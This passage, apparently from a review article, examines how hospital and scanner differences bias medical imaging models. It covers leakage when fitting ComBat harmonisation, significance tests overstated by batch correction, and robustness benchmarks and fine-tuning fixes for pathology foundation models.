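Nieto and colleagues report no test at a site absent from training. For age and sex, they used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled data into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other four. Every site appeared in both training and testing, with the same association between site and label, so a model that recognised the site would have scored well.

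At a new hospital, such a model would lose this advantage, and PrettYharmonize would have no estimate of the hospital's site effects. The results therefore support using the method, at most, at hospitals that supplied training data and whose mix of patients has not changed. A better test would keep the association in the training data and remove it from the test data. Testing on whole sites left out of training would be better still, but ComBat would first need a sample from each of those sites.

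*A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* describes a pipeline that harmonises data from new sites to match the training set. The adjustment uses the new sites' own scans, so a good result would apply only to hospitals that can supply a batch of scans before they start using the model.

### Fitting the correction inside cross-validation

Leakage can also occur without labels, when the correction is fitted partly to the test cases. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, measured this using brain scans of 1,740 healthy people aged 5 to 87 from 36 sites. They used cortical thickness and fractal dimension, a measure of how intricately the cortex folds. They fitted ComBat-GAM either once to everyone or separately to the training data in each round of cross-validation, then trained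 a classifier to identify the site. The table shows some of its balanced accuracies, where chance is one divided by the number of sites.

| People and measure | Chance | Before harmonising | Fitted to everyone | Fitted to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, thickness | 9% | 45% | 9% | 13% |
| Adolescents, fractal dimension | 11% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| Adults, thickness | 8% | 40% | 9% | 9% |
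| All ages, fractal dimension | 3% | 22% | 8% | 10% |

ComBat removed most of the site effect whether the team fitted it to everyone's data or only to the training data. It seemed to remove the effect completely in at least four of eight analyses when fitted to everyone's data, but in only one, the thickness of the adult cortex, when fitted to the training data. Researchers who harmonise all their data first may therefore report that the site effect has gone when data from new patients would still show it.

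This distortion is greater when sites are small. In simulations with 36 sites of 25 people each, the classifier named the site correctly in 1.0% of cases after ComBat had used everyone's data, well below the chance rate of 2.8%. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 2.5%. With 250 people per site, the two figures were 2.1% and 2.7%. Accuracy probably falls below chance because ComBat gives all sites a common average. If the test cases from a site lie slightly above that average, the training cases from the same site must lie slightly below it, which steers the classifier towards other sites.

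Leakage from fitting ComBat to everyone, instead of only to the training data, had a small effect on age predictions in the real data. The largest gap in the eight analyses was for thickness across all ages, where the mean error was 7.35 years with ComBat fitted to everyone and 7.55 years with it fitted to the training data. In one analysis, fitting it to everyone gave slightly worse predictions. Marzi and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸ for these gaps, but these come from repeating cross-validation 100 times on the same people, so they are weak evidence that another group of people would show the same gaps.

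Both versions probably contained a larger leak. The team set ComBat to preserve the effect of age, so adjusting a test scan required the age that the model then had to predict. Nieto and colleagues' results suggest that this leak matters much more than which data researchers use to fit the correction. In their age experiment, moving the fit from all the data to the training data raised the error by about half a year, while withholding the age label raised it by more than 11 years. Marzi and colleagues also give no error for unharmonised data, so their study can't show whether harmonisation improved the predictions.

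### Moving to another scanner

In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, a random forest could identify which of two collections a British brain scan came from, even after careful preparation of the images. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 99% depending on the preparation, although the study matched 296 people from each collection for age and sex, and both scanners came from the same manufacturer. Aligning the brains more closely to a standard template made the collection easier to identify, possibly because resampling the images leaves traces.

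The same study shows how removing a real signal can make a model depend more on the scanner. Men have larger brains on average, which helps a model classify sex. One type of alignment preserves brain size, while another stretches every brain to a similar size.

| Training and test data | Brain size kept | Brain size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both collections, matched for age and sex | 82.6% | 79.7% |
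| All women from one collection, all men from the other | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.6% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

With brain size removed, accuracy rose to 99.0% where the scanner used for an image indicated the correct answer, and fell to 62.2% in the worse of the two tests on another collection. The paper concludes that current approaches to harmonisation cannot remove scanner bias. Its evidence does not support so broad a conclusion, because it tested standard image preparation and not ComBat.

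Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023) tested the harmonisation method ComBat in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*. They trained four neural networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and two other conditions on scans from one manufacturer's machines, then tested them on scans from two other manufacturers' machines. With ComBat, accuracy rose in 13 of 60 comparisons, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 41, once by 14 percentage points. The team seems to have harmonised the test scans together with the training scans, which should have favoured ComBat.

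Kushol and colleagues suspect that the way they applied ComBat was at fault. They adjusted every point of the image separately, whereas most successful uses adjust a limited set of measurements, and the images lost some fine detail. ComBat may also have erased signs of disease, but this is probably not the main explanation, at least for Alzheimer's disease, because the share of patients was fairly similar across the three manufacturers. The study gives strong reason not to apply ComBat to whole images for a neural network, but it does not settle whether harmonised measurements would help a model work on another manufacturer's scanner.

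### Exaggerated confidence in group differences

Preserving the label during harmonisation also causes problems before anyone trains a model, because researchers often use harmonised data to decide which measurements differ between patients and healthy people. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show that ordinary significance tests on data harmonised this way can greatly overstate the evidence for a difference.

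When most patients come from one site and most healthy people from another, only comparisons within a site can separate the disease from the scanner. If site *i* has aᵢ patients and bᵢ healthy people, the information about the difference is proportional to

Σᵢ 1 / (1/aᵢ + 1/bᵢ).

A test that ignores the sites assumes instead that the information is

1 / (1/Σaᵢ + 1/Σbᵢ).

In Nieto and colleagues' dementia experiment, one site had 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other had the reverse. For these numbers, the first formula gives 18.2 and the second gives 55, so the test understates the standard error by a factor of about 1.7. If the disease had no effect, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 26% of the time. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would not help, because both quantities would grow by the same factor.

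Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which some batches contained only one of the two. When they adjusted the data with ComBat, set to preserve differences between treatments, 2,011 genes appeared to differ in expression between the two drugs. When they left the data unadjusted and included batch in the statistical test, only 11 did. They prepared the data differently from the original study, so 2,011 is not the original study's count. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls the second, safer approach a one-step method because it corrects for batches and tests for differences in a single model.

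These results concern significance tests on gene activity, not predictions. The same overconfidence could still affect a predictive model if its developers used such tests on harmonised data to choose its inputs, because many of the chosen inputs could be noise. Testing the model on separate data would reveal the problem, but only if the developers had kept those data out of both the harmonisation and the selection of inputs.

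### Checking a published result

Readers can find some of these problems in a paper without access to its data. For example, in *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) harmonised several kinds of brain measurement with ComBat and reported an AUC of 0.90 for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

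Researchers should estimate the harmonisation adjustment from the training data alone, and separately in each round if they use cross-validation. Yuan and colleagues did fit ComBat to the training data and then apply it to the test data. The test data must therefore have come from sites represented in training, so the AUC does not describe performance at a new hospital. The AUC is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.00. The reported sensitivities and specificities imply a test set of 40 people, 11 of them with Alzheimer's disease.

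**Did labels enter the adjustment?** A paper should list every attribute that ComBat preserved. If the list includes the diagnosis, or something that nearly determines it, the test scores are suspect. If it does not, ComBat may have removed some of the disease's effect on the data, and readers need to know how many patients and healthy people came from each site. Those counts would also let readers work out the score a model could get from the site alone, as in the bottom row of the table above. Yuan and colleagues write that ComBat preserves biological variability, but their description of the harmonisation does not name the attributes it preserved.

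If a classifier can still identify the site from harmonised scans with accuracy far above chance, a model could still use the site as a shortcut. Accuracy at chance can also indicate a problem. If one hospital treats most of the patients, correctly harmonised scans should still show more disease there, so a classifier should be able to guess the hospital better than chance. The fairest test therefore compares people who are alike apart from the site. Serra and colleagues tried to identify the site among healthy people only, and Marzi and colleagues calculated chance levels by shuffling site names among people of similar age. Yuan and colleagues' methods section describes no such test, so readers cannot tell how much of the AUC of 0.90 depends on the site.

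## Whether large pretrained models still depend on the source of their input

Harmonisation tries to remove source differences already in the data. Some developers hope that pretraining on enough varied data will make it unnecessary. A foundation model for pathology learns from slides of many organs, prepared and scanned in many laboratories, and turns each small patch of a slide into an embedding. A hospital then trains a much smaller classifier on the embeddings. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that such a model should cope with new stains and scanners better than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, because its pretraining slides come from many centres. This pretraining would even help with causes of variation that nobody listed, if the slides happened to contain them.

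There is evidence that large pretrained models can be robust to changes in the source of their input. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled staining and scanning. It found "encouraging robustness" in several foundation models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), robustness to hospital differences had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data across 20 pathology models, so the amount of data accounts for just under half of the variation in robustness (0.692² = 0.48). *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) suggests that the variety of the data may matter more than the amount.

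### Reading the hospital from the embedding

Pretraining has not made the source of a pathology image irrelevant, because a patch's hospital can still be predicted from its embedding. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) ran 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, through ten public models. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, predicted the centre correctly for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83%.

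The team also traced the models' mistakes. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common label among the patches with the most similar embeddings, so the team could list the neighbours responsible for each wrong answer. If the centre had no effect, about a fifth of those neighbours would come from the patch's own centre for breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The centre clearly influenced which mistakes the classifier made, but this doesn't show how many would disappear without that influence.

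Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) later presented a larger study in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. Its benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres. All 20 models in the study depended to some degree on which hospital an image came from. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports that an image patch's hospital could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

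The same statement describes a classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. PathoROB tests for such errors by training classifiers on data in which the diagnosis is increasingly correlated with the hospital. It therefore shows the effect a strong correlation can have, but not how often one occurs in hospitals' training data.

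Some of the PathoROB researchers work for Aignostics, a company that has since used the benchmark to show that its own model, Atlas 2, is robust. An independent group in the Netherlands also found hospital effects in 20 models, so the main finding does not depend on the company.

### The robustness index

PathoROB's main score compares the effects of tissue and hospital on which patches end up close together. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

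| Neighbours | Same tissue class | Same hospital | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Tumour, hospital B | Yes | No | 2 |
| Normal tissue, hospital A | No | Yes | 3 |
| Normal tissue, hospital B | No | No | 0 |

Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS the number with another class from the same hospital. The robustness index is

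SO / (SO + OS),

which is 2/5, or 0.4, in the example. For a whole dataset, PathoROB adds up SO and OS over all patches before dividing. It leaves out the five tumour patches from hospital A because their closeness could come from the tissue, the hospital or both.

The first version of the index, from de Jong and colleagues, divided the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital. In the example, that is 7/8, or 0.875. This ratio can exceed 1, and neighbours that share both class and hospital pull it towards 1 because they count in both the numerator and the denominator. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Some papers, including *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), still use the ratio, so two papers that report a "robustness index" may be reporting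 different quantities.

Even the newer index's scores are hard to compare across datasets, because the score expected by chance depends on the number of hospitals. With two tissue classes and two equally represented hospitals, an embedding that placed patches at random would score 0.5. With five hospitals, each patch would have four times as many possible SO neighbours as OS neighbours, and the same embedding would score 0.8.

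### A margin for every patch

The index can also leave out most of the data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that it used only 10% to 46% of the patches from the Camelyon breast cancer slides, depending on the model. The index is calculated from each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, and a patch contributes nothing if all 11 share its class and hospital. On Camelyon, the first SO or OS neighbour typically ranked about 149th out of 20,400. The scores of two models can therefore be based on different patches. On the study's other two datasets, at least 67% of patches counted.

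Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that exists for every patch:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest SO patches and d_OS the average distance to the five nearest OS patches. If these distances are 0.20 and 0.30, the margin is 0.2. A positive margin means that similar tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital.

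The median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across the 20 models and was positive for 13 of them. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports earlier findings that these models encode the centre and scanner more prominently than biology, but this is too general to describe the typical patch for those 13 models. Still, the hospital dominated for some patches with every model, from 9% of patches with GenBio-PathFM to 99% with Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, 0.20, but the margin was zero or negative for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. The average margin of the worst tenth of patches was negative for every model on all three datasets.

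A much simpler measure, the accuracy with which a nearest-neighbour classifier identifies a patch's hospital, ranks the models in nearly the same order. The higher this accuracy, the lower the model's median margin, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Part of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined, because the classifier succeeds when a patch's neighbours come from its own hospital, and the margin falls when patches from that hospital are close. Grisi and colleagues accept that the margin adds little to the simpler measure for ranking models. They see the margin's advantage in identifying vulnerable patches, but have not yet shown that it helps diagnose the failures of a particular model.

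They tested whether the margin predicts harm, using PathoROB's method of strengthening the site–label association in the training data. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals represented in training and 0.64 to 0.85 on others. The older index predicted this loss about as well on the training hospitals, so a developer who only wants to choose between models could use either.

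### How far more slides help

The Camelyon margins can also help test the hope that scale will solve the problem. The table combines them with the training sizes of eight models trained on images alone, as listed in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Training slides | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
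|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| H-optimus-1 | Over 1 million | 0.08 | 21.9% |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.05 | 31.5% |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | About 170,000 | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| UNI | About 100,000 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | About 58,000 | −0.21 | 93.2% |

Among these models, those trained on more slides almost always had a higher margin. This is stronger evidence for an effect of scale than the overall correlation of 0.692. However, the models trained on more data also tend to have larger networks, so the number of slides may not explain all of the increase in margin.

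Models outside the table show that other factors matter too. CONCH, trained on about 20,000 slides and then on 1.2 million image-text pairs, matched Virchow2's median margin. Midnight-12k, trained only on The Cancer Genome Atlas, reached 0.11 and beat H-optimus-1. DINOv2-B, pretrained on ordinary photographs, had a median of 0.05, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology models. It was worse than all of them at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue, but the hospital was harder to predict from its embeddings than from any of theirs. Pathology pretraining seems to make both the tissue type and the hospital easier to predict from a model's embeddings.

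Scale has not yet removed the hospital effect. Virchow2 was trained on about 31 times as many slides as UNI, yet a classifier could still identify the hospital from its embeddings with 96% accuracy. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 million slides, and still describes the lack of robustness to scanner and staining differences as a problem in the field.

### The same slides on five scanners

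A hospital's signature reflects its scanner, staining, tissue preparation and sometimes its patients. Thiringer and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect by scanning each of 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines from three manufacturers. They used 14 pretrained networks, 13 of them for pathology, to produce embeddings. They then trained classifiers on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas to predict tumour grade and routine markers, and tested them on the Stockholm slides.

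The AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities changed. Suppose a new scanner adds 1 to the log-odds of every prediction. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% on the old scanner would have a predicted risk of 54% from the same slide on the new one, crossing a 50% threshold, but the AUC would not change.

None of the 14 networks was reliably robust to a change of scanner, and robustness did not depend in any simple way on training data, model size or release date. Models trained on images and text seemed the most robust but were not among the best at the prediction tasks. These results are less favourable to scale than the Camelyon margins. The two studies used different measures. Camelyon's hospitals also differed in more than their scanners, so pretraining on more slides may help more with staining and tissue preparation than with scanners, though neither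 study can confirm this.

### Repairing the embeddings

Retraining a foundation model from scratch is expensive, so several teams have tried to fix existing ones. The best-documented method is SPECTRA, from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*. It uses the PLISM collection, which has images of the same tissue under many combinations of stain and scanner. Each training step picks two combinations and 900 positions on the tissue. Given a patch from the first combination, the model must find the patch from the same position among the 900 from the second. All the candidates share a stain and scanner, so recognising either doesn't help.

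If s is the similarity between two embeddings, the loss for one patch is essentially

−log [ exp(s_match / 0.07) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.07) ],

where the sum runs over all 900 candidates. Suppose the matching patch has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 899 each have 0.5. The fraction inside the brackets is then 25%. Raising the match to 0.95 increases it to 41% and lowers the loss. SPECTRA leaves the original network fixed and trains small added components, which make up less than 5% of its parameters.

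A second team (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains on ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. According to the SPECTRA paper, the preprint had no methods section as of September 2026, so other researchers could not reproduce the procedure. The table gives the average robustness index for the five models that both teams tested.

| Model | Before | After SPECTRA | After Filiot and colleagues' method |
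|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Scores also rose, but by much less, on benchmarks that were not used to decide when to stop SPECTRA's training. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose by 0.002 to 0.017, and the average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

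Filiot and colleagues claim a 43% improvement in performance. That figure is the average fall in each model's summed rank on three benchmarks, and small changes in scores can change ranks a lot. On the two benchmarks with a simple average score, the scores rose from 0.398 to 0.411 and from 54.9 to 56.6. Their most striking result was for Phikon-v2 on Camelyon. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings from three hospitals with the same scanner model formed one cloud, and the two hospitals with other scanners each formed their own, so the "hospital" signature was probably largely a scanner signature. After fine-tuning, the hospitals were mixed and the main division was between tumour and normal tissue, although the fine-tuning had used no data from the five hospitals.

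Calibration did not improve reliably. On an ordinary benchmark, the average calibration error rose for four of the seven models after SPECTRA, and for five of the ten after Filiot and colleagues' method. Thiringer and colleagues found that a patient's predicted risk can change when a laboratory changes scanners, and neither team's benchmarks directly measure this.

SPECTRA also lowered scores on one set of tissue images from The Cancer Genome Atlas in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Cancer type and institution are often correlated in that collection, so the models may have lost the ability to use the institution as a shortcut for predicting cancer type. They may also have lost real information about the tissue. The SPECTRA team says its experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

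Other fixes leave the foundation model unchanged. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar comparison between scanners while training for a particular task, so a laboratory would have to repeat the work for each new task. Correcting the stain in the images and then the batch effects in the embeddings reduced the losses in PathoROB but did not eliminate them. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) trains a small adapter with strong augmentation, which needs no paired scans, and reports fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

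Training on a little local data may be a cheaper remedy. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that accuracy at a Swedish site improved rapidly when even a small share of the training slides came from that site. The study covered only two sites, so the amount needed elsewhere could differ.

When a laboratory changes scanners, it can also rescan old slides on the new machine and compare the two scores for each slide. Unlike the correction that Roschewitz and colleagues used for mammograms, this does not assume that the share of ill patients stays constant, because both sets of scores come from the same patients. The shift in score probably varies between slides, so the laboratory would need to rescan a batch to estimate the average shift and how much it varies.

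### Other cameras and general-purpose models

The pattern is similar for ordinary photographs. On Baek and colleagues' ImageNet-ES photographs, DINOv2-g, a much larger pretrained network, lost far less accuracy than ResNet-50 under new camera settings. Large-scale pretraining greatly reduced the camera's effect but did not eliminate it.

Such photographs are weak evidence about robots. When someone moves a robot's camera, objects appear in different places relative to its arm, and a wrong movement changes what the camera records next. A robot could fail when its camera moves even if its vision network recognises objects well under new camera settings. Tests of robots therefore need to measure whether they complete tasks with changed cameras, as well as how accurate the vision network is.

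### When a readable source does harm

An embedding can reveal which hospital its input came from without causing a classifier to make errors. Suppose the embedding consists of two numbers, a slightly noisy measure of tumour and a perfect record of the hospital. If tumours are equally common at both hospitals in the training data, the second number doesn't help a linear classifier, which gives it a weight near zero. If one hospital supplies nearly all the tumours, the second number predicts the diagnosis well, and the classifier will rely on it.

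Results on prostate biopsies from two centres support this distinction. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that produce one embedding for a whole slide, and the centre could be identified almost perfectly from the embeddings of all four. As the team strengthened the association between centre and diagnosis in the training data, the models lost on average 6.5%, 7.8%, 18.9% and 24.5% of their above-chance performance. How easily the centre can be identified is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own. The margin was also an imperfect guide, since the model with the smallest loss had a slightly negative median margin and the model with the next smallest loss had a clearly positive one.

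But a source can also cause errors when it has no association with the label. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses every part of the embedding, so it cannot learn to ignore the hospital. Patches from the same centre could therefore contribute to errors in de Jong and colleagues' study even for cancers that all five centres supplied. A linear classifier can be affected even if it gives the hospital number no weight. In the two-number example, a new scanner might raise the tumour measure itself by 0.2 for every patch, and the classifier would then raise every patient's estimated risk. The Stockholm slides are a likely example, because all five scanners recorded the same patients and the probabilities still changed.

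Erasing every trace of the source would be a mistake because it would also erase real differences between hospitals' patients, as the batch-correction method ComBat can. To test whether a model's ability to detect the source is harmful, a developer can balance the diagnoses across hospitals so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis, then rescan the same slides on several machines and check whether the predicted risks change.

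Both checks require a record of the source, as do the robustness index and the margin. Grisi and colleagues note that the margin cannot identify a confounder that nobody has specified. These studies therefore leave open whether pretraining protects a model against causes of variation that nobody thought to record, which is the most ambitious hope for it.
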